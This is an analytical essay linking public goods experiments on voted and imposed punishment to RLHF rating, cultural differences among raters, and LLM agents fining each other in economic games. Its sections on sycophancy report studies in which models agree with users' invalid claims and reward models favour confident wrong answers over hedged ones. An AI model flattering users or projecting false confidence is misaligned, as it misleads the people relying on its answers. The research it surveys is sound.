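In several Western experiments, people cooperated more under a rule they had voted for than under the same rule imposed from outside. Vollan, Landmann and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation and authoritarian values*, tested whether this "democracy premium" also exists in China. The details here come from the 2013 working paper of the same title. The participants were 150 students at Beijing Normal University and 149 workers at a company in Hubei province, most of them migrants from rural areas.

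They played in groups of three, with 10 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.5. The rule fined anyone who contributed less than all 10 tokens a flat 2 tokens. Keeping everything gains a player $10 \times (1-0.5) = 5$ tokens, so the fine was too small to deter someone who cared only about money. The researchers chose a small fine to see how far people would follow a rule that didn't force them to. Everyone played once with no rule, once with the rule imposed and once with a vote on it. Groups changed between rounds, and players didn't see any results until the end.

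| Average contribution (% of endowment) | No rule | Vote on the rule | Imposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| Workers | 64 | 63 | 74 |
| All | 47 | 50 | 60 |

Contributions were highest under the imposed rule in both samples. But only 37 per cent of groups voted for the rule, so the middle column mostly reflects groups without one. Groups that adopted it contributed 59 per cent on average, almost the same as under the imposed rule. In an earlier experiment by Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld, whose design the researchers followed, the corresponding figures were 64 per cent with a vote and 38 per cent with imposition. The Chinese participants were unusual mainly in how well they complied with a rule they had not voted on.

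Simple averages can still be misleading, because people who voted for the rule also contributed more when there was no rule. The researchers therefore asked each player in advance what she would contribute if none, one or both of the others voted for the rule. They could then compare the same kinds of voter when the rule was chosen by vote and when it was imposed.

| Effect of voting, in tokens out of 10 | Rule in force | No rule in force |
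|---|---|---|
| People who voted for the rule | +0.52 | −1.63 |
| People who voted against it | −0.47 | −0.43 |
| All | −0.06 | −0.94 |

Voting made no overall difference when the rule was in force. When groups voted the rule down, voting lowered contributions compared with rounds in which no rule was offered. The drop was largest among people who had wanted the rule. The average effect of voting, weighted by how often groups adopted the rule, was −0.61 tokens.

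Vollan and colleagues argue that what the votes revealed about the other players' willingness to cooperate did not affect contributions, since supporters of the rule gave about the same whether one or both of the others agreed with them. But a supporter loses the vote only when neither of the others agrees, and their check doesn't cover that case. A conditional cooperator who learns that both of her partners rejected the rule has good reason to expect less from them and give less herself. Some of the apparent advantage of imposed rules may therefore come from supporters learning that the others rejected the rule, which could have the same effect in any country.

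The imposed rule raised contributions without raising earnings. Players earned an average of 12.0 tokens under it and 12.35 with no rule, because about half of them paid the fine and nobody received the money. If the fines had gone back to the group, earnings would have averaged about 13.

The evidence on individual values is more informative than the comparison with Western experiments. After the games, participants answered questions about how far people should obey authority. Among both students and workers, those who valued obedience more contributed more under an imposed rule than under one the group had voted in. They increased their contributions whether or not they had supported the rule. Those who valued obedience less cooperated more when the group had voted for the rule, much like people in the Western experiments. The difference among Chinese participants therefore matched the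 apparent difference between China and the West. This is a correlation, however, and people who value obedience may also differ in other ways.

### Whether legitimacy depends on local expectations

The results from Uganda and China suggest that people cooperate more with an authority they accept as legitimate, but that this acceptance doesn't always come from an election or vote. It may depend on what people expect of authority. A participant who thinks that people should do as they are told, for example, may accept an imposed rule as proper.

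This comparison is loose because the Ugandan farmers chose a person from a community they knew, while the Chinese participants voted on an automatic fine, and the proposal usually failed. The difference could come from the kind of authority as much as from the country. Researchers seem never to have tested peer and central punishment under the same rules in several countries, as Herrmann and colleagues did for peer punishment alone. Gatiso and Vollan (2016), in *Democracy and cooperation in commons management*, devised a suitable set of conditions for forest users in Ethiopia. Participants either chose a rule directly, elected a leader to decide on rules, or had a rule or a leader imposed on them. Using all four conditions in Uganda and China would separate the effect of the country from that of the institution.

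Even where people value a vote, it can help only if they vote for enforcement. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, sorted players into cooperative and uncooperative groups by their behavior in an earlier game. Both kinds of group generally complied and reached high contributions when the experimenters imposed rules with heavy punishments, but the uncooperative groups did not achieve this when they could vote on the rules.

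## Human ratings as rewards and penalties for AI models

Many developers train AI models on human feedback, which consists of people's ratings or comparisons of a model's outputs. The developer turns these judgements into rewards and penalties, so this is closer to central punishment than to players fining each other. How far the experiments on punishment apply depends on how the judgements change the model.

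### From comparisons to behaviour

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) outlines in a study of how language models express confidence. It works roughly like this:

1. A developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further on examples of people's instructions and good answers.
2. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the one she prefers.
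3. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score.
4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Developers commonly fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. It makes the probability $p$ that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

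$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If raters split evenly between A and B, the gap between the two scores is 0. If 90 per cent prefer A, the gap is 2.20. Adding 5 points to both scores doesn't change the gap. Fines in the sixteen cities worked the same way, because a free rider had a reason to contribute only if he would be punished less for contributing than for free riding.

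In the last step, developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Let $\beta$ be the weight of that penalty, and let $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ be the probabilities of an answer before and after training. With perfect optimisation,

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\;e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}.$$

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, and the untrained model gives A and B equally often. With $\beta=1$, the trained model gives A 60 per cent of the time, matching the raters' split. With $\beta=0.1$, it gives A 98 per cent of the time, so a weak preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of amplification under the same idealised conditions of unlimited data and exact optimisation, which real training only approximates.

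### How a rating differs from a fine

Researchers have rarely compared ratings with costly punishment directly, so the comparison has to start from how each of them works.

| | Peer punishment in the public goods game | Ratings in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the penalty | The punisher, from her own earnings | The developer, who usually pays the rater too |
| What happens to the target | It loses money | Training makes the answer less likely |
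| Can the target retaliate? | Not in the standard game, but in some versions | Not in ordinary training, where the model doesn't know who the rater is |

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid raters £9 an hour to score answers for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Marking an answer down cost a rater no more than marking it up. This removes the second-order free-rider problem, because nobody has to give up earnings for a benefit that others share. It also makes much of the punishment research less relevant, because the amount that students in Boston or farmers in Kenya will pay to punish is a poor guide to what people do when punishing is free. The evidence on whom people punish is more useful.

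A different problem is that paid raters may gain nothing by judging carefully. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes raters who have no real opinion about an answer and give a score just to complete the task. It recommends checking for unusually fast work and avoiding pay schemes that penalise careful thought.

The penalty also works differently. A penalty can deter an agent, change it through training or remove its access to something. Deterrence depends on what the agent expects. The Zurich students contributed more as soon as punishment became possible, before anyone had used it. Such a threat works only if the agent knows the rule, thinks it may get caught and cares about the loss.

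The training algorithm makes low-scoring answers less likely whether or not the model anticipates a penalty. Removing an agent's access to an account or tool prevents misuse even if the agent's inclinations stay the same. The Mbuti hunters threatened Cephu with a similar loss of access when one of them suggested that he leave.

The deterrence thresholds from the public goods game therefore don't carry over to RLHF. A fine of 11 tokens doesn't deter a selfish player who gains 12 by free riding, but even a small reward gap pushes a model slightly towards the higher-scoring answer. The thresholds matter more when AI agents penalize each other and can anticipate the penalties. RLHF is also limited because the reward model learns only from answers that raters have seen. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the reward model's scores may be unreliable if the trained model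 produces answers unlike those.

### Pooling raters who disagree

Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer answer A with probability 0.9, and the other 30 per cent prefer it with probability 0.2. If the developer pools their choices, A wins

$$0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.2=0.69$$

of the comparisons.

| Raters | Probability of preferring A | Reward gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (70%) | 0.90 | +2.20 |
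| Minority (30%) | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| All, pooled | 0.69 | +0.80 |

The reward model learns the gap of +0.80, which matches neither group's preferences. If the untrained model gives both answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.5, the trained model gives everyone answer A 83 per cent of the time. A model trained the same way on only the minority's choices would give A about 6 per cent of the time.

A 69 per cent win rate could also come from a population in which everyone mildly prefers A. The reward model can't distinguish the two cases unless the developer records who made each choice.

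Pooling ratings limits the harm that a few hostile or careless raters can do. In a group of four students, a contributor loses tokens to a single antisocial punisher even if the other two members approve of her. When thousands of raters are pooled, one odd rater barely changes the reward gap. But pooling also overrides a minority with a reasonable preference.

### Who the raters are

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare their Community Alignment dataset with two earlier ones. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, is about helpful and harmless answers, and PRISM is by Kirk and colleagues. All three are public, so they may not resemble the ratings that companies collect privately.

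| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Records which rater made each choice | No | Yes | Yes |

HH-RLHF averages almost 1,500 comparisons per rater, so the habits of a few people could noticeably influence a model trained on it. PRISM's raters were born in 75 countries, but all spoke English, and the sample leaned towards White, Western and educated people, as samples in behavioural research often do. The Community Alignment raters came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

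### How judgements differ by country

PRISM participants chose their own topics, received answers from up to four of 21 models and rated each answer on a slider. The models' ranking depended on where the raters came from. Compared with the overall ranking, one Google model fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of this variation is probably chance, because random samples of 100 participants also produced very different rankings. People in different regions also asked about different things, but people disagreed even when they asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

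Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, avoided differences in topic by giving the same material to people in different regions. They recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate how offensive English social media comments were. Each person rated 40 comments out of 4,554. One comment complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism. Based on the combined ratings, it was labeled offensive in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania, but not in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, or the Indian and Chinese cultural regions. If a developer hired raters in only one region, the labels could therefore depend on which region they chose.

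Single comments are weak evidence, though, because some had only three raters per region and one person could change the result. Over the whole dataset, region mattered less than such examples suggest, and someone from the same region was only a slightly better guide to a rater's judgement than someone from elsewhere. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was between 0.09 and 0.14 among people from the same region and between 0.09 and 0.11 among people from different regions. Davani and colleagues deliberately chose many comments that were likely to divide people, which lowers both figures. They also caution against treating any region's labels as more correct than another's.

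Zhang and colleagues found similar variety within countries. They asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the five countries, to choose between answers to everyday requests. The answers were written to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Every country had substantial numbers of people on each side of both value dimensions measured. The researchers also tested 21 language models, whose answers were much more uniform. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41 per cent of the human preference scores.

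Culture is also hard to separate from other influences on raters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists instructions, expertise and fatigue among the factors that change people's judgements, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines bias caused by changes in the rater's state. If a company's raters in two countries work under different instructions or for longer hours in one of them, a difference in their ratings may have nothing to do with culture.

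### Treating an AI agent as a partner

People in different countries may also disagree about how to treat an AI agent, regardless of the quality of its answers. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, tested this by comparing 600 people in Japan with 604 people from their earlier experiment in the United States. Participants knew whether their partner was a person or an AI agent, and each played one game.

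In the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second. The second player could then choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Other participants played a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players chose at the same time. The AI agent cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

| Share who cooperated | Japan, with a person | Japan, with AI | US, with a person | US, with AI |
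|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The clearest difference was among second players, who already knew that their partner had trusted them. Americans were less than half as likely to reward an AI agent's trust as a person's. Japanese participants rewarded an AI agent's trust only 10 percentage points less often than a person's, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap between AI and human partners was significantly smaller in Japan than in the United States in the trust game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

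The paper's summary describes the exploitation of AI agents as "absent in Japan", which is too strong. Karpus and colleagues calculate that they had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed there. A safer conclusion is that Japanese participants exploited AI agents less than Americans did. Japanese participants who did exploit an AI agent also reported more guilt, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans.

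*Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that studies consistently find less cooperation with AI partners than with people, and that researchers often link this to a belief that AI agents respond less to sanctions. The evidence is indirect for human feedback, because nobody in the experiment by Karpus and colleagues rated an answer or paid to punish an AI agent. Someone who feels little guilt towards a machine might rate it more harshly than she would rate a person, or just more candidly.

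### Do raters mark down honest or careful answers?

Raters come closest to antisocial punishment when they give a lower score to the more honest or careful of two answers, such as one that admits uncertainty or corrects the user's mistake.

Raters seem to mark down uncertainty, though only slightly. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined four sets of human feedback and found phrases such as "I think it's" in 5.02 per cent of rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9 per cent less often than plain ones. They also chose emphatically confident texts slightly less often than plain ones.

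A reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger bias. Its scores averaged 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings would mean that raters almost never choose the hedged one, but they chose it much more often than that. The test used openings without an answer after them, so it may exaggerate the reward model's bias when it scores complete answers.

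More recent reward models still have this bias. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), all the reward models tested significantly favoured a direct wrong answer over a hedged wrong one, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues, without experimental evidence of its own, that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one. The measured bias among raters is milder.

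Raters are sometimes right to mark down a hedged answer, since someone who asks for the capital of France has no use for an answer full of doubt. Favouring a direct wrong answer over a hedged one is harder to defend, because the hedge at least warns the reader.

The evidence on corrections comes from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a truthful correction. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the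 sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Agreement is fine when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge both how agreeable an answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. They applied this to HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from different models. The margins below show, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

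| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, which counts against the idea that raters teach models to flatter. But including ties makes the preference look weaker than it is. When ties are excluded, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. If two answers differed only in agreeableness, idealised training with $\beta=0.1$ would turn a 59 per cent preference into a 97 per cent one. Real answers differ in many other ways, so this is an upper limit on the effect of such a preference, but even a small bias among raters may be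 harmful.

Ratings therefore sometimes have the same effect as antisocial punishment, but probably for different reasons. Some students in the sixteen cities punished contributors out of revenge, whereas a model has usually done its rater no harm. Raters may mistake confidence for knowledge, or enjoy being told they are right.

Indiscriminate judging also does less damage in ratings than in the game. In the game, 35 per cent of students punished contributors as well as free riders. If the same share of raters chose at random between a careful and a careless answer, and the rest chose the careful one nine times in ten, the careful answer would win 76 per cent of comparisons and the reward gap would fall from 2.20 to 1.15. Training would still favour careful answers, though less strongly. It would favour careless answers only if enough raters preferred them.

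No study seems to have tested whether raters in some countries mark down honest or careful answers more than raters in others. Comparing Chatbot Arena with Community Alignment can't answer this question, because the datasets differ in their instructions and answers as well as their raters. *Relying on the Unreliable* recruited only Americans for its experiments on how people interpret hedges, and notes that hedging varies between cultures. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) conjectures that collectivist settings may encourage sycophancy as a sign of loyalty.

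Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by showing raters in several countries the same pairs of answers, translated into their own languages. The two answers in each pair would differ only in whether they admit a real uncertainty or correct a real mistake. All raters would need the same pay and instructions.

### Wider samples, separate models and written rules

Recruiting a wider range of raters is the most obvious remedy, and it need not be expensive. PRISM's 1,500 participants earned about £16,000 in total, at £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, excluding the cost of staff and models. In simulations with PRISM's ratings, Kirk and colleagues found that smaller groups of raters were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly, and that sampling only one group tended to leave others worse off.

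But the majority can still outvote a minority in a representative sample. In the pooling example, a developer who drew only 5 per cent of raters from the minority would get a reward gap of +1.86. Raising the minority's share to the correct 30 per cent lowers the gap to +0.80, and the model still learns to favour A. The gap would become negative only if the minority made more than 57 per cent of the comparisons.

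Recruiting a wider range of raters also achieves little if the model's answers are all alike, because raters can only reward the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four ordinary answers included one with traditional values only 15 per cent of the time. Asking a model to write four answers that represented diverse values raised this to 60 per cent. Training on such sets steered models towards particular values much more effectively, although that test used a language model in place of human raters.

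Another remedy is to train a separate reward model for each group, or a single model that can adapt to different groups. In the pooling example, this would recover both the +2.20 and the −1.39. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses PRISM's ratings for this purpose, while *CRISP* (2026) trains a reward model to judge whether an answer fits the norms of a particular culture. In the human evaluation for *CRISP*, two annotators scored 100 answers while looking at the relevant norm. This tests whether an answer fits a written norm, which may differ from what people in that culture would like.

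Separate reward models need enough ratings from each group, and the developer has to decide which group a user belongs to. The low agreement within regions in D3CODE suggests that many users would get a model fitted to preferences they don't share. Adapting to users may also increase flattery. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Those models received the profile in the prompt and were not trained on a group's ratings, but a reward model fitted to one group could similarly learn to favor answers that confirm that group's mistakes.

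Developers can also write rules for what raters or automated judges should reward. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an honesty scale on which a confident, entirely wrong answer scores 1 out of 5, an unconfident wrong answer scores 2 and "I don't know" scores 3. This counters the bias against uncertainty. But the judge has to know the right answer, and a model that always declined to answer would still score 3.

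Rules can also fail to remove disagreement between raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that raters who share the same values may still interpret "helpful" or "honest" differently. It recommends letting raters answer "unsure", but some groups may use that option more than others. In D3CODE, participants in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they didn't understand a comment about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese cultural region, although all the comments were in English. Discarding such responses would remove more ratings from some regions than from others.

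A well-meant rule can even reward the wrong behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote scoring rules for an automated judge that either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage flattery. They then trained a small language model on the judge's scores. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher under the rules that emphasised these values. Rules based on randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. A developer can look for such side effects by testing the trained model on claims it ought to correct, but someone still has to choose those claims, and on moral questions raters may disagree about that too.

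## Punishment among AI agents in experiments

Ratings change a model whether or not it anticipates them. When AI agents can fine each other, though, deterrence matters again, because an agent may contribute more to avoid a fine. Agents may also waste their tokens fining one another. Researchers have tested both possibilities by having AI agents play the public goods game and similar dilemmas.

In some experiments, agents learn from scratch by reinforcement learning, discovering through trial and error which actions earn rewards. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) put such agents in a simulated world where one kind of berry was poisonous but took effect only after a delay. The agents learned to avoid this berry better when others punished them for eating it. Adding a rule against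 eating a harmless berry raised the group's rewards further, because it gave the agents more practice at enforcing and obeying rules.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2023), every agent could see all the sanctions in its group. The agents learned from these sanctions which behaviour the group disapproved of, and the designers built in a motive to punish it. Norms emerged, and under some conditions they made the group better off. The built-in motive removes the second-order free-rider problem, so the experiment can't show whether agents would give up reward to punish without that motive. These agents would presumably also learn to punish contributors if others in their group did.

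Language-model agents need no training for the game. They receive its rules and history as text and reply with a decision. Their training data probably includes descriptions of the human experiments, which makes their choices harder to interpret.

### Rewarding instead of punishing

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted the 2006 game in which people chose between a community with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds with the original payoffs, in which a token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token and a token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target. The prompts explained the rules but set no goal. The researchers ran the games between January and March 2025.

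An agent earned 40 tokens in a round if nobody contributed or punished, and each contributed token added 0.6 to the group's earnings. The last column gives a rough estimate, based on these figures, of the tokens punishment destroyed per agent per round. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riders | Earnings | Lost to punishment |
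|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% | 39.8 | 3.4 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% | 43.7 | 1.9 |
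| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% | 37.0 | 10.6 |

Every model rewarded more than it punished, while the people in the 2006 experiment gave 1.66 punishments for each reward. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the models understand deterrence, but rewards can also deter free riding if agents withhold them from free riders. In a group of seven, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20 of its tokens instead of contributing them. If each of the other six gives contributors about 2.6 tokens more than it gives free riders, that gain disappears. When everyone contributes, the rewards cancel out and the group loses nothing. The averages don't show whether the agents were this selective.

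Punishment was still expensive, because each token spent on it destroys four in total, while a reward only transfers one from one agent to another. By this estimate, GPT-4o-mini's groups lost 7.5 tokens per agent per round to punishment, most of the 8.9 that their contributions had added. Agents using o3-mini at its highest effort setting earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed or punished.

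The o1 and o3-mini models are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering. Several of them often free-rode. o1-mini once explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, which is correct for a single round without sanctions. But at low and medium effort, o3-mini hardly ever free-rode and settled on a moderate contribution. All the reasoning models tested came from OpenAI, so the result could reflect something about their training other than the training to reason. Also, o1-preview and the high-effort o3-mini played only one game each.

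### When the option to punish lowers contributions

In the game with two communities, a model's contributions and its choice of community affect each other, so the results don't isolate the effect of punishment. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve models in the standard game with and without a punishment stage. All were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

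The option to punish lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53 per cent of the endowment. Some of the others had little room to improve. Without punishment, five of the eleven models with usable results already contributed at least 89 per cent of their endowment in the last round. In human groups, punishment mostly prevents contributions from declining, but they declined in only one of these eleven models.

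The agents also punished heavily, spending a median of 2.5 points each per round. Each point spent took three from the punished agent, which removed another 7.5. Punishment therefore destroyed 10 points per agent per round, while full cooperation adds only 12.

Across eleven models, contributions fell more in those that spent more on punishment (a rank correlation of −0.84). Two models never punished, and their contributions didn't change. This correlation can't show how an agent responds to being punished, so it doesn't establish Bin Tareaf's conclusion that agents respond in the opposite way from people. If agents fined contributors and free riders alike, contributing wouldn't protect an agent from fines, and giving less would be the sensible response.

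In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) examined whom the agents punished. The experiment used the rules of the sixteen-city game and six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The last column shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed, so a positive number means that agents who contributed more were punished more.

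| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.3 | +0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.2 | +0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.3 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | −2.0 | +0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.2 | +0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Contributions fell slightly at every model size. In three of the six models, agents that contributed more received more punishment, which resembles the antisocial punishment seen in cities like Athens and Muscat. Revenge doesn't seem to explain this, because whether an agent had been punished in one round was almost unrelated to how much it punished in the next. The pattern was also strong in the first round in the 1.5-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, before any agent had been punished. But in the 7-billion-parameter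 model, low contributors received more punishment in the first round, so these figures are unstable.

The largest model's result is more puzzling because it punished low contributors. If the last column counts punishment points from the whole group, an agent could avoid 0.25 points for each token it contributed, more than the 0.2 points needed to make contributing profitable in this game. A player who knew this pattern and cared only about its own earnings would have contributed everything, yet average contributions stayed at 7.5 tokens. Poor targeting therefore can't fully explain why agents didn't contribute more.

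Teo argues that the models settle on a way of playing and don't revise it. When the prompt stated what the others would contribute, the largest model raised its own contribution by about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each extra token, much as human conditional cooperators do. Over ten rounds of actual play, though, its contributions didn't decline as people's do, and telling it that a round was the last made almost no difference. Agents like this would be slow to learn from a fine. But the mere threat of a fine raised contributions in Zurich, so punishment can also work without anyone first learning from a fine.

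The amounts of punishment in this experiment are uncertain because the software recorded any reply it couldn't read as a decision not to punish. The drops in contributions at 0.5 and 32 billion parameters are also small enough to be due to chance. The draft is better evidence that punishment brought no clear gain at any model size than that it did harm at every size.

### Rules from a search and rules from a vote

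If agents don't work out how to punish well, written rules might help. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026) compared two ways of producing rules for agents based on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In their public goods game, six agents received 10 tokens a round for 40 rounds, and the pool was normally worth 1.5 times what they put in. Each token an agent spent on punishment took 3 from its target. After every ten rounds, the program removed the poorest agent.

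In the deliberation condition, the agents started with no rules. Every ten rounds, each agent could propose two amendments, which needed a majority vote to pass and were not debated. In the evolution condition, a search program wrote the rules before the game began. It used a language model to revise candidate sets of rules, tried them in simulated games and kept those that scored well. Under the resulting rules, agents were to contribute all 10 tokens, announce this every round and spend 1 token punishing anyone who had given less.

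Such a rule is a strong deterrent if everyone follows it. With six agents, one that keeps all its tokens gains 7.5 and loses 15 when the other five punish it. Even with only two agents left, it gains 2.5 and loses 3.

The paper measures outcomes with a stability score,

$$S = 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C.$$

In the public goods game, $V$ is the share of agents that survive to the end, and $C$ is the share of tokens they spend on punishment. Because the program always removed four of the six agents, $V$ was one third in every run, and the paper reports a $C$ of zero throughout. The score therefore depended only on $P$, the agents' average wealth divided by what full contribution would earn. That divisor changes with the multiplier, since full contribution earns 15 tokens per round when the multiplier is 1.5 but only 7.5 when it is 0.75.

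This matters for the paper's most striking result, that the evolved rules scored highest at a multiplier of 1.5 but lowest at 0.75, below both the deliberated rules and no rules. The table converts the scores back into tokens per round for each agent still in the game, assuming that removed agents keep their wealth but earn nothing more. This assumption fits the reported values.

| Multiplier | No rules | Deliberated rules | Evolved rules | If everyone kept everything | If everyone contributed everything |
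|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 14.8 | 10 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 10 | 7.5 |

The reversal is real, since agents with the evolved rules did earn least at the lowest multiplier. But the score is misleading about how it happened. The evolved rules scored between 0.47 and 0.48 at all three multipliers, even though earnings under them fell by half. Agents without rules scored much higher at a multiplier of 0.75 than at 1.5, although they earned less.

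The reversal is also weak evidence about punishment. At a multiplier of 0.75, every contributed token makes the group poorer, so the agents made their group poorer by following the instruction to contribute everything. Even at 1.5, the experiment doesn't show that the punishment rule helped, because if all the agents obey the instruction to contribute 10 tokens, there is nobody to punish. Running the same rules without the punishment clause would show whether the clause made any difference.

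Agents without rules may have punished more than the paper reports. When the multiplier is 1, contributions only move tokens between agents, so average earnings without punishment should be 10 tokens. Agents without rules earned 8.7. One punishment token per round for every three agents would account for the gap, although some unrecorded fault in the games could also have caused it. The agents had a reason to punish, because the program removed whoever was poorest. An agent could survive by making a rival poorer than itself, even a rival that contributed fully.

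In experiments by Niranjani and colleagues, deliberating agents adopted penalties, such as deductions for contributing too little, in 29 of 30 runs. The agents assumed that some authority would collect these, but the simulation contained none. They therefore seem to have been willing to penalise each other but left enforcement to somebody else, as many people do when they can hand over the power to punish. Niranjani and colleagues instead emphasise that the agents never proposed paying to punish each other, and infer that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the table behind the claim counts only the rules that the agents adopted, not everything they proposed, and only 10 of the 30 runs were public goods games.

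The search also had more guidance toward punishment than the amendment process did. Its instructions described the punishment option and the scoring formula, and a model that assessed candidate rules had to consider whether those rules used punishment strategically. The instructions for proposing amendments mentioned neither punishment nor free riding.

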